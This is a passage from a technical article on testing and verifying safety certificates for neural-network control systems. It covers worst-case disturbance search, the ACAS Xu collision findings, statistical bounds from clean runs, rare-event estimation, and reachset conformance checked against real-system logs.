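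Grids become too large when a system has many variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 points for the small loop but 10²⁴ for the competition's quadrotor, which has twelve variables. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* trains one network to estimate the value function and another to choose the commands and disturbances. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the slope of a learned value function to pick the most harmful disturbance at the current state, simulates one step and repeats. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) samples many disturbance sequences, averages them with more weight on the harmful ones, applies the first disturbance in the average and then plans again.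 This method needs no learned value function.

Testing can safely use an approximate answer because the disturbance it suggests produces a real run of the loop. If that run violates the certificate, the violation is real even if the approximation is poor. If the run shows no violation, the loop may be safe or the approximation may be poor.

A simpler shortcut is to choose the push that raises the barrier function B the most at each step. This finds the worst sequence in both versions of the small loop, but it can fail when a push takes time to act. If the disturbance changes a vehicle's speed and B depends only on its position, then in a discrete-time model the next value of B is the same for every push, so the rule cannot distinguish between them. A value function avoids this problem because it accounts for later steps.

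Testers can also use gradients to find the worst sequence. If software can differentiate the simulator, it can compute how much each push affects the final state of a run. In the small loop, the derivative of x(T) with respect to w(t) is 0.9^(T−1−t), which is always positive. In the flipped loop it is (−0.9)^(T−1−t), which alternates in sign. Setting each push to 0.1 where its derivative is positive and −0.1 where it is negative gives the exact worst sequence after a single simulation, whereas a random draw has odds of 2 in 10²⁶.

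Only a linear loop is this simple. With a neural controller, the derivatives change from run to run, so the search has to take many steps and can stop at a local optimum. *RADIUM* (2024) points out that gradient searches typically return a single counterexample, which may be only a local worst case. It combines gradients with random sampling to escape local optima and find more failures. Gradients also don't help with discrete choices, such as whether a collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend.

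### How verifiers restrict the disturbance

Verification also requires choosing which disturbance signals to consider, and the proof holds only for those signals. Two problems in the competition for verification tools show this. Sasaki and colleagues state openly how the tools model the disturbance, so neither problem involves a bug.

JuliaReach treats the model car's acceleration error as an unknown constant, so it ignores variation in the error over time. If the network did not react, an error of up to 0.0001 could change the speed by at most 0.001 and the distance travelled by at most 0.005 over the ten seconds. These changes are small compared with the target area of 1.2 by 0.4, but the variation could still matter because the network does react, which can amplify the error or reduce it. In JuliaReach's simulations, the car also reaches the target only at the last moment, which leaves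 little room for delay.

One can check whether a constant error is the worst case by computing how an error at each moment affects the final state. If these effects all have the same sign, a constant error is the worst, at least for errors this small. If the signs vary, as they do in the flipped loop, the constant model leaves out the worst case.

In the VerticalCAS problem, the disturbance is the pilot's choice among up to three accelerations every second. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and a pilot who always flies closer to the other aircraft lead to opposite verdicts.

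A hand calculation shows how close the two cases are. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other one, and the system advises against descending from the first second onward. The pilot must then accelerate upwards by 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared until the descent stops. The vertical separation in feet is:

| Pilot's choice | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
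| Always 8.05 | 110.5 | 100.1 | 97.7 |
| Always 9.39 | 111.2 | 102.8 | 103.8 |

The limit is 100 feet, so the weakest correction fails by 2.3 feet and the middle one passes by 2.8. Of the 27 possible sequences of choices over three seconds, four cause a violation. If the starting height is also random, between 129 and 133 feet, about 5% of runs fail. Random testing would work well here if the pilot's choices vary, but a tester who fixes the pilot to the middle choice would never see a violation.

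The pilot who always flies closer may not be the worst one either, because that choice is the worst only for the next second. Flying closer can make the network give a stronger instruction that leaves the pilot no choice. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for both pilots at an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, but these proofs do not strictly cover pilots who mix their choices.

The tools could cover every sequence. Three choices at each of ten steps make at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences per starting state. Many share their first steps, so a program would have to compute at most 88,572 single steps, which takes very little time. This would settle only one starting height, and there is a continuum of heights between 129 and 133. To cover a whole interval, the program would also have to check that the network gives the same advice throughout it. CROWN-Reach already does this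 for its two pilots, taking about 0.27 seconds for the worst one at 19.5 feet per second. At 0.27 seconds per sequence, checking all 59,049 one after another would take less than five hours.

### Collisions that random simulation rarely finds

The best-known study of such rare failures in a neural controller concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers first stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers later proposed compressing an early version into 45 neural networks. Most work on these networks had checked the output for given inputs without simulating the flight that followed. In the study, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the complete loop of networks and aircraft prevents collisions.

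They made the task as easy as possible for the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every instruction at once. Each second, the network chooses between no turn, a weak turn and a strong turn to either side. A collision here means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. The method works backwards:

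1. Divide all collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible instruction, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the network on the rounded values, and keep the states for which it gives that instruction.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. At that distance the system is not yet active, so the state is a permitted start.
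5. Replay any such start on the original system, without rounding. If there is no collision, halve the cell size and try again.

Much of the method's efficiency comes from searching backward from the collision zone. That zone covers about one part in 15,000 of the area in which the system operates, and the search skips encounters that end with the aircraft miles apart. With the largest cells there were 1,267,200 cases to check, yet the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed it.

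In one case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. Without the system, there would have been no collision. In another, the aircraft collide after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the network's input jumps and its advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

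They then measured how often random simulation would have found a collision. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each, with starting states drawn uniformly, and repeated this for aircraft that start at different altitudes. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch had 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 runs. Aircraft that start at different altitudes collide only if they are also close together when their altitudes match. The average for these was 0.07 collisions per batch, or one in 21 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no collisions.

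Nearly all the collisions found by random simulation involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, which is misleading because collisions also happen when the aircraft is fast. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two speeds, but its figures are clear.) In 150 million same-altitude runs, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, while the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second. When the altitudes differed, the highest speed was 343 feet per second in random simulation and 964 in the backward search. An engineer who relied on the random runs might have wrongly declared the system safe above 500 feet per second.

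An earlier evaluation had also used 1.5 million simulations, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the chance of a near collision at about one in 10,000. The simulations produced collisions, but the results could not show whether the noise or the system had caused them. The evaluation measured how much the system reduced overall risk, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions itself.

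Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof covers only whole seconds and applies to the system with rounded inputs, which Teuber and colleagues describe as a surrogate for the real one. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so one can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that their method could be extended to continuous time. Neither limit affects the collisions they found, because the replay used the original networks, and checking only whole seconds can miss collisions but cannot produce false ones.

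Later work looked for every fault instead of single collisions. Teuber and colleagues studied networks for the vertical version of the system, which advise pilots to climb or descend. They checked whether the networks always follow rules for safe advice that other researchers had already proved correct. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two of the eight networks safe, excluding any advice that there is no conflict. For each of the other six, they listed every region of inputs with unsafe advice, finding between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one example, the network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. A complete list takes hours to compute, but unlike a collection of random failures, it also shows which conditions are safe.

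### Small regions near the edge

Unsafe regions can be small even without any disturbance. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front, and about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. They retrained it twice, starting some of the runs in the unsafe regions they had found. They could then prove the network safe except where the distance was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1. Distances went up to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, so the remaining region is about four millionths of the state space. A tester who picked states uniformly at random would need about 240,000 tries on average to hit it.

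Small unsafe regions typically lie where a collision is closest, because states near the edge of the safe set leave the controller little room for error. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) warns that uniform sampling can miss such thin regions, and adds a gradient search for them during training.

Some verification methods leave out states near the edge of the safe set. Teuber and colleagues tried to prove the car's safety with NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets. NNV could not represent the set's curved edge, so they had to leave out a strip next to it. With one choice of settings, NNV then reported the original network as safe for distances between 2 and 3, although that network has known counterexamples. Tests that start close to the edge directly check such a proof, because they concentrate on the states it left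 out.

### Violations after the run has ended

In a slow loop, a test can end before a violation occurs. If 0.9 is replaced with 0.99 in the small loop and the largest push is reduced to 0.01, the true limit is still 1, but under the worst disturbance the state reaches only 0.634 after 100 steps and doesn't pass 0.8 until step 161. A 100-step test would be long enough for the original loop but too short for this one. The 159-second collision shows the same effect in a realistic system, since a two-minute simulation would have missed it.

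The necessary length of a run can be calculated in advance for a linear loop, but there is usually no such formula for a neural controller. Reachable tubes have the same limitation, and Teuber and colleagues object that a car's safety should not depend on the length of the trip. In their comparison, NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car stays safe for 0.1 seconds when it starts from 0.009% of the states.

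Testing the conditions of a barrier certificate one step at a time avoids long runs. In the slow loop, the condition to test is that no permitted push leads out of |x| ≤ 0.8. A push of 0.01 moves the state from 0.795 to 0.797, which is still inside, but the same push from 0.799 leads to 0.801. The failing states form a strip only 0.002 wide at the edge, and the strip gets thinner as the loop gets slower. A search for single steps therefore still needs gradients or many samples near the edge.

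### False certificates of safe systems

If the loop is safe even under the worst disturbance, a test that looks only for unsafe behaviour will pass any certificate, including a false one. The seven certificates that Ren and colleagues refuted were false certificates for safe loops. Only a test of a certificate's own claims can expose such an error.

The error can still do harm later, when someone relies on the certificate for a new purpose. In the earlier example, the unsafe set of the small loop begins at 1.2, so the loop is safe even though the certified limit of 0.8 is false. If an engineer trusts the certificate and installs a barrier at 0.85, a constant push of 0.1 drives the state into the barrier at step 19.

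## How much does a long record of clean runs establish?

Suppose a tester simulates a controller N times and sees no violation. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. The usual 95% bound rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05, with ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If a controller passes n independent random runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A thousand clean runs therefore support a failure probability of at most about 0.3%, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

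Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra runs. If the tester accepts a risk β of being wrong instead of 5%, the upper bound on the failure probability after N clean runs becomes ln(1/β)/N. For β = 10⁻¹⁶ that is about 37/N, so reaching the same bound takes only about 12 times as many runs as at 95% confidence. Making the bound a thousand times smaller at the same confidence level takes a thousand times as many runs.

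The rule requires that all N runs test the same controller and that the tester draws them independently from one distribution. Retraining the network resets the count to zero. Runs from a falsification tool do not count either, because the tool chooses each input based on earlier scores. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that most such tools therefore give no answer about whether the system is safe when a search ends without a violation.

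### The bound applies to one distribution

The probability p depends on how the tester draws the runs. A million 16-step runs of the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with independent uniform disturbances, would almost certainly all keep |x| within 0.8. The rule of three then gives a failure probability of at most three in a million. This bound is correct, since the true probability is far lower, but the certificate |x| ≤ 0.8 is still false. If the tester instead drew one disturbance per run and held it constant, |x| would exceed 0.8 in about a fifth of sufficiently long runs.

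The collision-avoidance study by Bak and Tran also shows, in a realistic system, that a long clean record doesn't rule out failures. Each clean batch of 1.5 million runs with aircraft at different starting altitudes supports an upper bound of one in 500,000 on the collision rate. The measured rate was far lower, so the bound is correct, but the system still causes collisions.

Even a failure probability of exactly zero would not prove a worst-case certificate. Under a continuous distribution, any single disturbance sequence has probability zero, so one that causes failure could still exist. Proving the certificate requires some information about the untested points.

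### Turning samples into proof

A Lipschitz constant supplies that information. It is a number L such that a function's values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose a certificate requires F > 0 throughout a box, and a test finds F = 0.1 at one point. If L is 10, F cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.01, so this one test shows that F > 0 throughout a small cube around the point.

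Here distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, so the cubes have sides of 0.02. A box of side 2 needs 100 test points per dimension, if the margin is at least 0.1 at every point. That is 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10²⁴ for the competition's twelve-variable quadrotor. At a billion tests per second, the larger grid would take about 32 million years.

The method works well for the small loop. If x and w each change by at most 0.05, the next state 0.9x + w changes by at most 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. We can check the certificate |x| ≤ 1 by dividing the permitted pairs (x, w) into squares of side 0.1 and testing the 40 centres. The largest next state from a centre is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.905, so the next state from any permitted pair is at most 0.905 + 0.095 = 1. No step therefore leaves |x| ≤ 1, and these 40 single-step tests prove the certificate for all time.

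The same grid gives 32 centres for the false certificate |x| ≤ 0.8. All 32 tests pass, because the largest next state is 0.725. But 0.725 + 0.095 = 0.82, which is above the limit of 0.8, so the tests do not prove the certificate. A tester who ignored the margin would have accepted the false certificate.

Covering whole runs is far harder, because each step of the disturbance adds at least one dimension. With 100 disturbance values per step, a grid over 16-step sequences has 10³² points. The covering argument is practical only for conditions that involve one or a few steps, such as those of a barrier certificate.

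Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use a grid of this kind as a verifier. Their condition on how the certificate changes must hold at every grid point with a margin of

ζ = τ × L_B × (1 + L_f × (1 + L_π)),

where τ limits the distance from any state to the grid, and L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the controller. The constants multiply, so the margin grows quickly. If each of them is 5, ζ is 155τ, and a margin of 0.1 requires a τ below 0.00065.

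Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, note that Lipschitz methods can handle large networks but are generally very conservative. Their own method computes separate bounds for each region and splits the regions where the bounds are loose. Anyone who uses a Lipschitz constant also has to prove that it is valid, because an estimate from samples can miss the place where the function is steepest. A controller that switches between discrete commands, such as a collision-avoidance system, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

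### Estimating rare failures

If the random disturbances used in simulation closely match those in real operation, the failure probability is worth knowing, even though it cannot prove a worst-case claim. Plain random simulation needs many runs to estimate it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* gives the relative variance of the estimate as (1 − p)/(pN), where p is the failure probability and N is the number of runs, so a typical error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁶ takes 100 million runs. Rare-event methods make failures more frequent in simulation and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

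Importance sampling works as follows:

1. Choose a new distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common.
2. Draw inputs from the proposal and simulate them.
3. Weight each failure by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of draws.

The estimate is correct on average if the proposal covers every failure that the original distribution can produce. If the proposal misses some of them, the estimate can be too low. In the small loop, one in 720 of the pairs (x, w) breaks the false certificate's third condition, and these pairs form two equal triangles in opposite corners. Suppose a tester knows only about the corner where both values are positive and samples from the rectangle around that triangle. The rectangle covers one 720th of all pairs, so every weight is 1/720. About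 half the draws fail, and the estimate is 1/1,440, half the true value. Repeated experiments give similar estimates and no sign of the other triangle.

If the tester reused this proposal for the flipped loop x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t), the estimate would be zero, because the failing pairs lie in the other two corners.

Mixing in a few draws from the whole range removes the bias but makes the estimate unstable. If one draw in a thousand comes from the whole range, an experiment with 1,000 draws has about a one in 1,440 chance of hitting the neglected triangle. A single hit carries a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 1. Without a hit, the estimate stays near 1/1,440. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where a proposal can produce many more failures and still give a useless estimate because it neglects failures that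 matter under the original distribution.

Two recent papers propose ways to limit the danger. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with a staged search to handle systems that can fail in several ways. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds for a finite number of weighted samples and uses them to certify sets of starting states. Such bounds generally need a limit on the weights, so the proposal must not sample any region too rarely.

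Multilevel splitting leaves the distribution unchanged and divides the route to failure into stages. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out a version with fixed levels:

1. Choose a score that measures progress towards failure, and a rising series of levels that ends at failure.
2. Simulate M runs and count how many reach the first level. Save the complete simulator state of each run when it gets there.
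3. Start M new runs from the saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and count how many reach the next level.
4. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the success rates of all the stages.

If multilevel splitting uses six levels and 10% of runs pass each one, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. A thousand runs per level, or 6,000 partial runs in all, give a typical error of about 23% under ideal conditions. Plain simulation needs about 18 million full runs for the same accuracy. Splitting depends on randomness after each restart, because if the restart state alone determines the rest of the run, every copy repeats the original.

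*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses how much the choice of score and levels matters. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to financial derivatives, sets the levels during the simulation based on how far the runs have got. This avoids levels that almost no run can reach, but a poor score can still give misleading results.

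Suppose half of all runs reach the first level by a common route, and one in a million of those goes on to fail. One run in 10,000 reaches it by an unusual route, and half of those fail. The true failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 runs in the first stage, there is a 90% chance that none takes the unusual route. The estimate would then be about 100 times too low, even if it were exact for the common route.

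Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure and does not estimate a probability. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbance at each step. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to prefer plausible failures. If the disturbances are uniformly distributed, all permitted sequences are equally likely and the penalty makes no difference. Others can replay any failure the agent finds, but a search that finds none does not bound how common failures are.

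### Part-X and its probability bounds

Part-X, which both searches for violations and estimates how common they are, treats the robustness value as an unknown function on a box of inputs. It proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate some inputs in each region of the box, and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the kind used in Bayesian optimisation, to their robustness values.
2. Use the model to choose further inputs that are likely to have low values.
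3. Estimate how low and how high the function could plausibly go in the region.
4. If even the low estimate is positive, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the high estimate is negative, classify it as violating. Otherwise split the region.
5. Keep sampling the classified regions, mostly where the model still gives violations a fair chance, and reopen a region if the new data contradict its label.
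6. Stop when the budget runs out or every remaining region is classified or too small to split.

Part-X's output includes bounds on the violating share of the box's volume. Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the misclassified volume, but they assume that the function is piecewise smooth, the models' parameters are known and the initial models pass a statistical check. In practice, a program has to estimate the parameters from the same simulations. A 95% bound from Part-X therefore depends on how well the models fit, whereas the rule of three needs no model of the function.

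For the yearly falsification competition, Khandait and colleagues publish 95% bounds from Part-X, which had a budget of 2,000 simulations, alongside results from uniform random sampling, so the two can be compared. The table gives results for the fixed input format. The random-sampling estimates divide violations by simulations, assuming each trial that found no violation used all 1,500 simulations. Where random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the violation rate.

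| Requirement | Part-X trials with a violation | Part-X bounds on violating share | Share from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below speed 120 for 20 s | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | below 0.02% |
| Magnet settles, 3% tolerance | 10 of 10 | 0 to 13.6% | 0.36% |
| Steam pressure stays in range | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.0027% | below 0.02% |
| Last two of five cars regain a gap of 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | below 0.02% |
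| Five cars all keep gaps above 7.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| F-16 does not hit the ground | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.7% |

The first three rows are consistent. Part-X also did well at searching for violations of the speed requirement, finding one after about 31 simulations on average, while random sampling never found any.

The upper bounds of zero are wrong or at least doubtful. For the gap of 8, ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten trials, so violating inputs exist, though they may be very rare. For the gaps of 7.5, Part-X itself found violations in every trial but still reported an upper bound of zero, while random sampling suggests about one input in 1,400 causes a violation. Each input has 40 values, 20 for the throttle and 20 for the brake, so 2,000 simulations give the models very little information about such a large space.

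The F-16 result is harder to explain. The input is only three starting angles, which rules out a large search space or a restricted signal shape as the reason. Random sampling found a crash in all ten trials, after 147 simulations on average, and ARIsTEO and ATheNA also found one in every trial. At random sampling's rate, 2,000 uniform samples would contain about 14 crashes. Either Part-X ran a different setup or its models missed the dangerous region. The competition's validator does not support this aircraft, so it confirmed neither result, and Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the bounds in depth.

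### Sampling a learned reachable tube

Statistical guarantees are more common for learned reachable tubes, where full verification is often impossible. A network approximates the value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and the slope of this function also supplies the controller. Training errors can make the network mark unsafe states as safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test such a set in four steps:

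1. Take the set S of starting states that the network marks as safe.
2. Draw N states from S independently.
3. Simulate the learned controller from each one and count the number k that fail.
4. Choose a risk β and find the smallest ε for which N draws, each failing with probability ε, would produce k or fewer failures with probability at most β.

With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of S is at most ε. For k = 0, the last step reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the rule of three for any chosen β. The method comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint on a continuum of cases with constraints on random samples and may discard some of them.

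Conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error rates to a model's outputs, compares a new case with a ranked set of earlier ones. Lin and Bansal prove that it gives the same bound here. It also gives a full distribution for the safe share, which is Beta with parameters N − k and k + 1.

Lin and Bansal's running example has three cars that must stay at least 0.25 apart, a system with nine variables. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled starting states led to a failure, which supports the claim, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ lowers that figure only to 99.974%. An earlier method could certify a set only if no sampled state failed. Lin and Bansal enlarged the certified set by about 45% by accepting 99.974% instead of 99.999%.

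Retraining the network on simulated outcomes made it rank the starting states better. At 99.99% safety, this enlarged the certified set by 2.3% for the cars and 9.58% for a landing rocket. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, only the retrained network yielded a certifiable set.

These results do not establish a reachable tube in the strict sense, which must contain every run. A share ε of the set may be unsafe, and the test does not show where those states lie. If a real vehicle started from them 100 times as often as the sampling did, a bound of 0.01% would allow a failure rate of 1%. The simulations also included no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding random disturbances would bring back the problem of the small loop.

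Later papers build this test into the design. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) compute a correction δ from samples and treat only states with a learned value above δ as safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a learned safety controller should take over from an ordinary one. All three guarantees are statistical, so a single unsafe state in the certified set does not contradict them.

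### When the certificate itself claims a probability

Some certificates only bound the probability of a violation, treating the disturbance as random with a known distribution. Mathiesen and colleagues require a function B that is never negative, is at most γ at every starting state, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and rises by at most β per step on average (here β is a rate of increase, not a risk of error). The probability of entering the unsafe set within H steps is then at most γ + βH, because the average of B can grow only to γ + βH and B must reach at least 1 for a run to become unsafe.

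The small loop has such a certificate if its disturbances are independent and uniform. Let B(x) = x²/0.81, which reaches 1 at the edge of the unsafe set |x| ≥ 0.9. After one step from x, the average of x² is 0.81x² + 0.00333, so B rises by at most 0.0041 on average. Starting from x = 0, where B = 0, the chance of entering the unsafe set within 22 steps is therefore at most 22 × 0.0041, or about 9%. The constant push of 0.1 drives the state into the unsafe set at step 22, but this doesn't contradict the certificate, because the certificate allows some runs to fail.

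The replay procedure for ordinary barrier certificates would raise false alarms here. A push of 0.1 from x = 0 increases B by 0.0123, three times the permitted average. Testing the condition requires simulating many random steps from the same state and averaging the results.

Simulation can refute the overall claim if failures are too frequent. For a simulated car, Mathiesen and colleagues certify a safety probability of at least 0.87 from every starting state, so the failure probability is at most 13%. If 30 of 100 runs from one starting state failed, the claim would almost certainly be false, because if it were true, at least that many failures would occur less than once in 10,000 such experiments. Stronger claims take more runs to refute. For a linear system, the certified failure probability is at most 31 in a million. If the true value were 100 in a million, a tester would need around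 100,000 runs to see ten failures, when about three would be the most expected under the certified bound.

A certified lower bound on safety may be far below the true value, so seeing fewer failures than it allows does not contradict it. The small loop's true failure probability over 22 steps is many orders of magnitude below the certified 9%. A set of 33 clean random runs would support the same 9% figure at 95% confidence, and more runs would soon tighten it. Unlike the runs, the certificate carries no sampling risk and holds for the worst starting state, provided its conditions and the assumed distribution are correct.

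These claims are also hard to test because they cover the worst starting state. Suppose that runs from 1% of the starting states fail half the time and runs from the rest never fail. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, well below a limit of 13%, but the certificate is false. The tester has to repeat runs from each starting state separately and allow for a few of the thousands of states showing many failures by chance.

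Zhi and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 starting states at every noise level. Their certificates give both upper and lower bounds on the safety probability, so a proportion of safe runs above the upper bound could also have contradicted them. The simulated results lay between the bounds. But the published comparison uses averages over all the starting states, which could hide a false bound at some of them.

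The training method weakens this evidence further because it rewards lower bounds close to the simulated safety rates. Good agreement is therefore partly a result of training, and the bounds might still match the simulations on average even if the verifier had a bug.

Some of their certificates make the stronger claim that every run stays safe under any noise within its range, which a single failing run would refute. They found no failures in any system with such a certificate. For two systems that also had no failures, they could not find an ordinary certificate but did find one with a two-step lookahead, which confirmed what the clean simulations had suggested but could not prove.

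A reachable tube can also be probabilistic. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, a tool that samples runs and builds a tube meant to contain all possible runs with a chosen confidence. If a replay finds a valid run outside the tube, that tube is wrong, but the method may still be sound because it allows a small share of tubes to be wrong. To refute the chosen confidence, a tester would have to build many tubes and show that more of them fail than it allows.

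## What can logs from the real system show that simulation cannot?

A simulator built from the certified model repeats the model's mistakes. If the model's wind is too weak, for example, the wind is too weak in every simulated run. *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* (Liu and Althoff, 2018) points out that model-based tests can miss a dangerous situation no matter how accurate the model is. A log records states and commands from the real system, so it reflects the real wind and can refute the model.

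### Inferring the disturbance

In the small loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), two consecutive states determine the disturbance between them:

w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.9x(t).

The residual check compares this inferred value, called the residual, with the certified bound of 0.1. Suppose a log contains a step from 0.50 to 0.58. Without a disturbance, the next state would have been 0.45, so the residual is 0.13. No permitted disturbance could have produced this step, so the certified model does not describe the real system.

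This is neither a condition violation nor a behaviour violation. A state of 0.58 is far from any unsafe set, and the certificate B(x) = x² − 1 is still correct for the model, but it no longer applies to the real loop. If pushes of 0.13 can persist, the state can approach 1.3. In the earlier example where the unsafe set begins at 1.2, such pushes would drive the state from zero into the unsafe set at step 25.

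The residual combines all of the model's errors, so it does not identify the cause. The wind may be stronger than assumed, or the coefficient 0.9 may be wrong. Comparing residuals at different states can help separate the two. If the true coefficient were 0.95, the error would add 0.025 to the residual at x = 0.5 and 0.05 at x = 1, whereas wind would usually not depend on x.

Sensor error weakens the check. If each reading may be off by up to 0.02, the true disturbance in the logged step was at least 0.56 − 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.092 and at most 0.60 − 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.168. Part of this range lies within the bound, so the step no longer proves that the disturbance exceeded it.

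A third reading can refute the bound. If it is 0.652, the second step has the same residual of 0.13 and the same range as the first, so neither step refutes the bound by itself. But the first state was at most 0.52, and two full pushes of 0.1 could raise it to at most 0.81 × 0.52 + 0.19 = 0.611. The third state was at least 0.632, so the three readings together refute the bound. Over more steps, the excess push accumulates but the sensor error does not.

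### Reachset conformance

The last calculation compared a reading with the set of states the model could have reached by then. *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) generalizes this comparison into a relation between a system and its model. A system is reachset conformant to a model if, for every input and at every moment, all the outputs the system can produce lie in the model's reachable set. Outputs are the quantities that sensors measure, so the relation does not require access to the full state. If the relation holds and the model's reachable sets never touch the unsafe set, the real system is safe too.

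A safety proof can carry over from a model to the real system even if their individual runs don't match. In an example from Roehm and colleagues, the real output swings between −0.5 and 0.5, while every run of the model stays constant at some value between −1 and 1. The model's set of possible outputs always contains the real output, so a proof that the model's output stays between −1 and 1 also holds for the real system. An older relation, trace conformance, requires the model to reproduce every real run. More properties then carry over, but safety does not need them, and the models become bloated.

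Tests can refute conformance but cannot prove it. A measurement that may be off by ε refutes the model only if every point within ε of it lies outside the reachable set. In the small loop, one step after the first reading, the model's reachable set ends at 0.568 and the true state could be as low as 0.56, so the measurement does not refute the model. After two steps, the reachable set and the range of possible true states no longer overlap, so the model is refuted.

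Real test drives are slow and expensive, so the choice of which ones to record matters. Roehm and colleagues generated 5,000 random two-second manoeuvres for a car and selected four that together covered at least 96% of the state space a simple model reaches across all 5,000. They then compared the simple model with a detailed 28-variable model, which they used in place of the real car. The four manoeuvres refuted many versions of the simple model, although one random selection did better.

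When a log contradicts a model, engineers can enlarge the model until it fits. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, do this by optimisation. They add sets of possible disturbances and errors in the starting state to the model, then size them so that the reachable sets are as small as possible but still contain every measurement. In the small loop, the three noisy readings require a disturbance bound of at least 0.111. The verifier must then recheck the certificate with the new bound. B(x) = x² − 1 now fails because the state can reach almost 1.11, but another certificate could still prove that the state stays below 1.2.

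If a tool can only compute sets that are larger than the exact ones, a measurement may fall inside the computed set only because that set is too wide. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the later verification to use the same method or one that gives even wider sets.

An enlarged model fits its own data by construction, which is no evidence that it covers other runs. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a statistical guarantee. If they fit p parameters to n recordings, the model contains a complete new recording with an expected probability of at least

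1 − p/(n + 1).

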